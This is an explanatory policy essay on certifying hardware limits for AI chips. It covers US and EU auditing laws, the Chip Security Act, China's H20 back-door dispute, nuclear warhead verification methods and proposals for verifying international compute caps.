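California's two laws of September 2026 take the opposite approach, setting standards for auditors without making developers hire them. Under SB 813, a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can become an "independent verification organization". Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

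The law (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) allows an auditor to accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, but not a fee that depends on the result. The agency must have procedures for suspending auditors over conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor cybersecurity. It must also consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Competitors could be valuable because they know which questions a rival would rather avoid, but they may also share an interest in keeping the standards low.

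Under SB 813, a court hearing a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system can consider an audit that followed the state's standards, but the audit doesn't settle the case. The same rule seems right for hardware certificates, because a vendor whose certificate fully protected it from lawsuits would have less reason to fix a flaw that the laboratory had missed.

The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct the audits it covers without registering, and the agency can remove auditors who break the rules. Legislators softened one of these rules before passing the law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), earlier versions would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The summary of the enacted version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking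 part in the audit. An auditor could therefore apply for a job with the company as soon as the audit ends, unless another of the law's conflict-of-interest rules prevents it.

SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls, processes or systems an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. That definition could cover a chip, but neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires a built-in limit, so for now a certifier of the hospital's card would probably fall outside it.

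### The White House Accord and European law

Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord includes NVIDIA, the best-known vendor of AI chips, which laws aimed at model developers may not reach. But the accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor under the accord would examine a chip only if the company agreed to include it.

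The EU's AI Act requires outside assessment for only some high-risk systems. For most of the uses it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants, the provider checks its own system and declares that it complies, which the Act calls internal control. Some biometric systems need assessment by a notified body, an outside assessor that an EU country has designated. AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, goes through the product's usual procedure, which often involves a notified body.

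An amendment that The National Law Review reported in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay makes little difference to a limit on training, because the Act's extra duties for developers of models above 10²⁵ operations don't include a certificate from a notified body. Ansari also found no independent technical check of the totals these developers report.

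The EU's Machinery Regulation comes closer to certifying a built-in limit, in this case a physical one. From 20 January 2027, it requires an outside organisation, called a notified body, to assess safety components before sale if their behaviour can evolve through machine learning. An example is a camera system that learns to recognise people and stops a robot arm when someone comes near.

However, this category covers only limits that learn and are part of machinery. It would exclude a fixed circuit that stopped the same arm, and a compute cap on a data-centre chip. Little of this law deals with the hardware discussed here, as the table shows.

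| Rule | Outside assessment | Could it cover a built-in limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Compulsory every year for large developers, from 2028 | If the developer's framework relies on one |
| California SB 813 | Voluntary | If another state law made the limit necessary |
| California AB 1405 | Doesn't require audits, but auditors must register from 2029 | On the same condition |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | If the company includes it |
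| EU AI Act | Compulsory for some high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | If the limit is part of such a system |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Compulsory for safety components that learn, from January 2027 | Yes, in machinery |

### Certifiers for the card and the compute cap

An accredited laboratory is the best choice to certify the hospital's card. It has the right skills, and nobody involved is likely to spend millions on deceiving it. Vendors could pay into a pool run by the accreditor, which would assign laboratories at random and have a second laboratory repeat a fifth of the tests. If an evaluation cost $300,000 and the vendor sold 30,000 cards, the evaluation would add $10 to the price of each card, and the repeated tests would add at most another $2. The hospital would still have to check for itself that the server had no second route to a network.

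A national compute cap needs a regulator to make the final certification decision, because only a regulator can demand chips for dissection and stop the sale of ones that fail. The regulator should set the scope of the evaluation before the vendor chooses what evidence to offer. Laboratories paid from a pooled fund could do most of the testing, with the vendor's engineers helping on routine work. The regulator should keep enough chip specialists on staff to notice when work assumed to be routine is actually unfamiliar.

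## Certification between states that distrust each other

A regulator that certifies a national compute cap works for the government that set the cap. Domestic courts, legislators and journalists can hold the regulator to account, but a foreign government can't. If a foreign government suspects that the chip has a back door, it can learn from the certificate only that a rival state is satisfied with the chip.

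The Common Criteria recognition agreement doesn't solve the problem of certification between states that distrust each other. Its members mostly trust one another's laboratories already, yet the agreement recognises Infineon's EAL4+ certificate only up to a lower level. China is not a member.

### What the US Chip Security Act requires

The Chip Security Act, an American bill to stop smugglers from taking AI chips to China, shows how one state might try to verify hardware on other states' territory. The bill covers where chips are rather than what they may compute, so it doesn't create a built-in limit.

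Reports conflict on what the Chip Security Act requires. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* says it mandates location verification, and Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* mentions compulsory location trackers on some chips. But the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists trackers as only one option, alongside on-site audits and legal attestations.

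Part of the explanation is that the bill changed. In 2025 it called for geolocation tracking, as Transformer reported at the time. A later version appears in Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which the bill's sponsor in the House of Representatives offered as an addition to the annual defence bill in June. It would require exported data-centre AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that reliably shows whether anyone has illegally diverted them to a "destination of concern", a category that includes China. Any of these could count:

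- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site
- periodic statements by an American company, or another body the Commerce Department considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
- location checks that use a trusted landmark server
- any other method that the department decides gives significant confidence

The June text therefore mandates verification but not location tracking. The Commerce Department chooses the mechanism and can set different requirements for different regions and companies, so existing company practice doesn't automatically qualify. An American company's statement counts only if the company keeps continuous control of the chips, including their operation and repair. An American cloud company could vouch for chips in its own data centre in Malaysia, but NVIDIA couldn't vouch for chips it has sold. NVIDIA's site inspections and location software might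 still qualify if the department approved them.

The duties fall on companies that export or design chips, and factories that only manufacture them are exempt. The department could verify locations itself, keep a record of every exported chip and its user, and demand the information it needs for this record. The June text also lets the department require companies to report chips that fail a check. The version a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), made this reporting compulsory.

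The Commerce Department's export-control bureau would run the system. The Congressional Budget Office expects this to require the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, who would also write regulations and process licence applications. NVIDIA's location software alone covers more than 100,000 GPUs, so the bureau would depend heavily on evidence that companies supply.

The department would have a year from enactment to issue its final rule. Rehman calculates that improved mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment. She also objects that "periodic" inspections could be announced in advance, giving smugglers time to move chips before the auditors arrive.

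The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Eastland, citing unnamed sources, reported that the last congressional leader whose approval was needed had agreed on 3 December to include it in the final defence bill. The final text was not yet public and both chambers still had to pass it, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Eastland's sources described the changes as minimal, and she expected the Act to require "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which fits the June text.

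### What the Act offers the other side

In this system the United States writes the rule, mostly American companies build the mechanism, and an American agency checks the result. A buyer's government gets no right to examine the location firmware or the landmark servers. Under the June text, the Commerce Department must prioritise confidentiality and cybersecurity when it designs improved mechanisms, but a foreign government couldn't check whether the department had done so.

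The kill-switch clause in the June text of the Chip Security Act also only prevents anyone from reading the Act as an instruction to require kill switches. It doesn't stop a company from adding one, and it doesn't change the Commerce Department's powers under other laws. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* overstates the clause by claiming that the Act explicitly forbids kill switches.

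Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, plans to propose a law next year that would go further by requiring each advanced processor to verify its licence before going online, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Foreign buyers have reason to care about what American law may require during a chip's life, as well as what it requires when the chip is sold.

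### China's questions about the H20

American proposals to track chips had already caused trouble for NVIDIA in China. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a less powerful accelerator that NVIDIA designed to sell in China under American export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and American experts' claims that NVIDIA's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no evidence of a back door in the H20.

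NVIDIA denied that its chips let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer denial titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He argued that any hidden control would be a weakness that hackers and hostile states could exploit.

Reber's argument gives NVIDIA a good reason not to build a back door, but it isn't evidence that the H20 lacks one. In conformity assessment terms, NVIDIA's denial was a first-party declaration. CBS News reported that NVIDIA now requires some foreign cloud companies to use its location software for Commerce Department audits, which may make the denial less reassuring to Chinese officials. The software is not a back door, because customers knowingly install it, but it shows that NVIDIA will help the American government monitor chips abroad.

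### What evidence could have satisfied Beijing?

Unlike most inspectors, Chinese laboratories could take H20s at random from Chinese data centres and dissect them, so NVIDIA had no chance to hand over specially prepared samples. But they would have needed the chip's layout to recognise an unwanted circuit. The layout is a trade secret, and American export controls might also have prevented NVIDIA from sharing it.

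NVIDIA could have given Chinese reviewers the firmware's source code and a reproducible build. That would have been good evidence about the firmware of July 2025 but little evidence about the next update, because NVIDIA holds the signing key and the US government might order it to sign something harmful. One solution would be for the chip to accept only firmware that a Chinese body had also signed. The US government might object, since the Chinese body could then block changes that US law required.

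Operators could also have kept the chips on an isolated network. This would block a remote shutdown command, but not a hidden timer or a trigger buried in ordinary data.

Britain tried something similar with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone-network equipment. From 2010, Huawei paid for a centre in Oxfordshire where security-cleared staff examined its products, and British officials later led a board that oversaw the work. In 2019 the board reported serious flaws in Huawei's software engineering, which British officials did not attribute to Chinese state interference. The centre's staff also struggled to show that the source code they had read matched the software running in British networks. In 2020 Britain decided to remove Huawei from its 5G networks after American sanctions forced the company to change its suppliers.

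Nearly a decade of access therefore gave Britain useful evidence but not lasting trust. NVIDIA offered China much less access. Even complete access might not have ended the H20 dispute, because Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

### What the host and the inspector each need

Nuclear arms control has a similar problem. Suppose a treaty requires a country to dismantle warheads. The country under inspection, known as the host, presents a sealed container and declares that it holds a warhead. Plutonium gives off gamma rays at characteristic energies, so inspectors could check the claim with a radiation detector. But a detailed measurement could also reveal the warhead's design.

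The host must be sure that the detector leaks no secrets, and the inspector must be sure that it measures accurately. A detector brought by the inspector might contain a hidden memory or transmitter, while one supplied by the host might have a hidden switch that makes it approve an empty container. Neither side can therefore satisfy the other with its own equipment or a certificate from its own laboratory.

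Specialists combine three techniques to deal with this. The first is an information barrier, which keeps the detailed measurement inside the device and shows only a simple result, such as a green light if the object contains plutonium of the declared kind and a red light if it doesn't.

The second approach is joint design. Engineers from both countries agree on every component, and each country keeps the complete drawings, so neither has to reverse-engineer the other's device. The engineers have good reason to keep the design simple, since each extra part is another place to hide something.

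Joint design doesn't ensure that the finished device matches the drawings. The third technique is to build duplicates and choose among them at random. Suppose the host builds ten devices, and the inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes the other nine home to dissect. If dissection reveals every alteration, the host can cheat undetected at most one time in ten. If it doctors two or more devices, at least one will be among the nine dissected. If it doctors only one, there is a 1 in 10 chance that the inspector picks that device for the measurement and so doesn't dissect it.

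The inspector can't take home the device that measured the warhead, because it may still contain secrets. The device used must therefore be chosen at random, and both sides must watch it from then on. The host is in an easier position because it keeps the used device, so a hidden memory does no harm unless something can transmit its contents. The host can also examine its own duplicates before it lets any device near a warhead.

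Both sides can test the chosen device on objects with known contents, one that should produce a green light and another that should produce a red light. A doctored device might detect the test, as Volkswagen's cars did, so this can't replace dissection.

### The UK–Norway Initiative

In 2007, Britain, a nuclear-armed state, and Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, began to study how a state without such weapons could help verify that another state had dismantled a warhead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states from helping others acquire the weapons, so the inspectors had to do their work without learning how to build one.

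The first full exercise took place in Norway in June 2009, with the countries' roles reversed, which put no British secrets at risk. Norway played a fictional nuclear-armed state called Torland, and British specialists played inspectors from Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the plutonium in a mock bomb, and the inspectors used seals, tags and radiation measurements to follow it through a staged dismantlement. A second exercise, in Britain in 2010, looked at how escorts could admit inspectors to a sensitive site while hiding what they were not allowed to see.

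Engineers from the two countries also designed an information barrier together and built prototypes. The prototypes used fairly simple electronics and showed the result only as a red or green light.

The partners reported that a nuclear-armed state and a non-nuclear one could work together on verification without spreading weapons secrets. They also found that both sides had to trust the same equipment, which favoured designing it jointly from the start. Seals and escorts could show that nobody had swapped the container during dismantlement, but not that it had originally held a real warhead. To establish that, the inspectors needed a measurement they could trust, which required an information barrier.

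The main weakness of this evidence is that Britain and Norway are allies. Each wanted the other to succeed, and neither had much reason to hide a switch in the detector. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on similar equipment from 1996 to 2002 under the Trilateral Initiative. They built and demonstrated prototypes, but no agreement put them into use. The technical idea seems sound, but its use between rivals remains untested.

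### From warheads to AI chips

In an AI treaty, the host's secrets would be its models, its training data and perhaps the exact size of its training runs. The inspector would want to know, for example, whether a run had stayed below 10²⁵ operations. A guarantee processor could work as an information barrier by reading everything that enters the AI chip and reporting only whether the work complied.

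Certifying AI hardware is harder than checking a warhead, partly because the electronics that both sides must trust are more complex. In 2019 the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser described an information barrier built around the 6502, a processor from 1975 with about 3,500 transistors. Its designers are very unlikely to have planned for cheating at warhead inspections decades later, and a laboratory can examine every transistor. A guarantee processor has to keep up with a modern accelerator and encrypt its traffic, so it can't be that old or simple.

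The other difference is that a warhead needs one measurement, whereas a data centre needs checking for years. A series of yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot, even though each one reveals very little. Suppose an inspector could change the rule and ask whether a run had exceeded 5 × 10²⁴ operations, then 7.5 × 10²⁴ or 2.5 × 10²⁴ depending on the answer, and so on. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten answers would narrow the total to about a thousandth of the original range (2¹⁰ = 1,024). The host therefore needs to control which questions the inspector may ask, as well as what each answer contains.

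### Guarantee processors with several governments in charge

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie propose that the participating governments jointly sign rule changes. The guarantee processor's design would be open, so no state would have to accept another's certificate.

States could agree to use devices that only prove what the chips have done, leaving governments to decide how to respond to a violation. They could also agree to have the devices enforce the rules automatically. Either kind of agreement could start with a few high-risk facilities or try to cover every chip that matters for AI.

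The first kind is easier for states to accept because no foreign signature can stop their chips, but it can't stop a prohibited training run either. The second kind can stop such a run, but it gives the participants joint power over one another's computers.

Aarne and Petrie use game theory to argue that an agreement covering all relevant chips could be stable, under what they consider reasonable assumptions about states' preferences and the risk of catastrophe. The conclusion depends on those assumptions, because a government that expected to win an AI race safely would have much less reason to stay in the agreement than one that feared losing control of the technology.

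The time needed to replace existing chips is also a problem. Based on Petrie and Aarne's estimate, work that started in January 2027 would finish between autumn 2030 and the end of 2034.

### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work, so that verification doesn't depend on a single device. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers.

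Independence matters because a cheat then has to defeat every layer. Suppose, for illustration, that each layer has a 40% chance of missing a violation. If the layers fail independently, the chance that all six miss it is only about 0.4% (0.4⁶ ≈ 0.004).

But some violations can escape detection by several layers at once. A secret data centre has no monitoring devices and sends no reports from its chips, so the first three layers can't detect it. If the three layers that rely on people each still miss 40% of violations, all three would miss it 6.4% of the time (0.4³). Those three would probably also fail together in a country that punished whistleblowers harshly enough.

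The layers could become available at different times. States could set up whistleblower programmes without waiting for new hardware, and could attach separate devices to existing chips once those devices are built and tested. Better features inside the chips would take longest, because they require new generations of chips. Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually verify agreements with these layers, but caution that many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attacks.

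### A data centre that both sides have verified

Harack, Trager and colleagues at Oxford University (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, consider what states could do if they trusted none of each other's AI hardware. One of their answers is a data centre that both sides have verified. The states would only have to agree that a small fraction of the world's chips are trustworthy, and could then use those chips to check the rest.

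For the compute cap, such a data centre could work as follows:

1. The host divides its training run into 100,000 segments of 10²⁰ operations each. It gives the inspector a hash of the model's weights at the start and end of every segment.
2. The inspector chooses 300 segments at random.
3. The host sends the weights and data for those segments into the verified data centre, which repeats the work.
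4. The data centre reports only whether the results match.

If the host had falsified 1% of the segments, repeating 300 of them would have about a 95% chance of exposing at least one falsified segment, as with the sampled chips. The 300 segments contain 3 × 10²² operations, which a hundred accelerators, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, could repeat in about nine days. The original run used 10,000 accelerators for 29 days, so the verified data centre could have a hundredth as many accelerators.

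Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the results wouldn't match exactly. The two sides would have to agree on a tolerance, and a cheat might hide something within it. The host also has to trust that its model weights are safe in the building. Both sides could guard the building, allow only one low-bandwidth connection out and destroy the storage afterwards, much as the host in a warhead inspection keeps the detector after it has taken a measurement.

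Repeating segments of the declared work shows that the host did it, but doesn't reveal work the host left out. To detect an undeclared run, the inspector also has to know how many chips the host owns and how busy they were. This approach needs monitoring equipment that both states trust around the sites being checked, but it doesn't need new AI chips there, so it might be ready before guarantee processors are widespread.

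| Proposal | How the host protects its secrets | Why the inspector can believe the result | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly controlled guarantee processors | The device reports only compliance, and the host has a say in rule changes | Open design and inspection of sample chips | New chips, and several years for old ones to become obsolete |
| Six layers | Monitoring devices limit what they report | A cheat has to defeat several unrelated checks | Some layers could start early, but others need years of work |
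| Mutually verified data centre | Its secrets stay in a building that both sides guard | Trusted chips repeat a random sample of the work | Both sides agree on the hardware, the site and the monitoring |

### Sovereignty

In the H20 dispute, the mere suggestion of an American off-switch led China's regulator to act. Governments therefore seem to object strongly to chips that foreigners can restrict.

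Supporters can reply that states already accept limits on their sovereignty when rivals accept the same ones, as when arms-control treaties let foreign inspectors into missile bases. This argument works only if the limits are mutual, and those in the Chip Security Act would not be, because the June text exempts chips inside the United States. A treaty could cover both sides' data centres, require each government's signature for any change to the rules, and begin with devices that report violations but can't shut anything down.

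Each state could then also veto urgent repairs, and states that distrust each other are especially likely to suspect that a repair hides a back door. Like the parties who sign firmware for the hospital's card, they would need to agree on an emergency procedure in advance.

### Abuse of power

A group of governments that controls the world's AI chips could use them for more than the agreed purpose. It might cut off a country outside the treaty, spy on companies, or protect its own members' lead in AI. Baker and colleagues accept that verification needs guardrails against abuse and the concentration of power.

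Some guardrails can be built into the hardware. If a device can only count operations and compare the total with a cap, no combination of signatures can turn it into a tool for reading private messages. A flexible guarantee processor offers less of this protection because it is designed to accept new rules. Its participants would have to rely on expiry dates, public logs and high voting thresholds, which help members who might be outvoted but not countries without a vote. A narrow mechanism therefore seems better for a first treaty, even though it would become outdated sooner.

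The monitoring equipment can also create unintended risks. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law objects that the Chip Security Act's mechanisms would add vulnerabilities to American chips. A flaw in a device that every participant had to install would be worse, because one attacker could use it against all of them. Using several independent designs would reduce this danger, but each state would have more to review.

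### Control of chip production

Because these proposals depend on only a few companies making advanced chips, the governments that control those companies have a reason to keep production concentrated, while everyone else has a reason to escape that concentration. For example, the defence bill that includes the Chip Security Act was also set to include the Match Act, which would press American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Chinese government may see verification as another part of a campaign to keep China behind.

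One reply is that production is already concentrated, and a treaty could at least subject it to shared rules. This won't persuade a country disadvantaged by that concentration. A more promising reply is to bring Chinese factories into the agreement. Guarantee processors may not need the newest manufacturing process, so China and the United States could each make their own from the same open design. A device could contain one of each and require both to approve a run, so that neither country could use a back door to approve a forbidden run alone.

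Such a device could still stop working if either processor withheld approval, so each country would have some power over the other's chips. Both countries would also have to let inspectors count the accelerators leaving their factories, since a factory that secretly made chips without guarantee processors could supply an undeclared data centre. So far, China and the United States have agreed to talk about AI but have not agreed to admit each other's inspectors.
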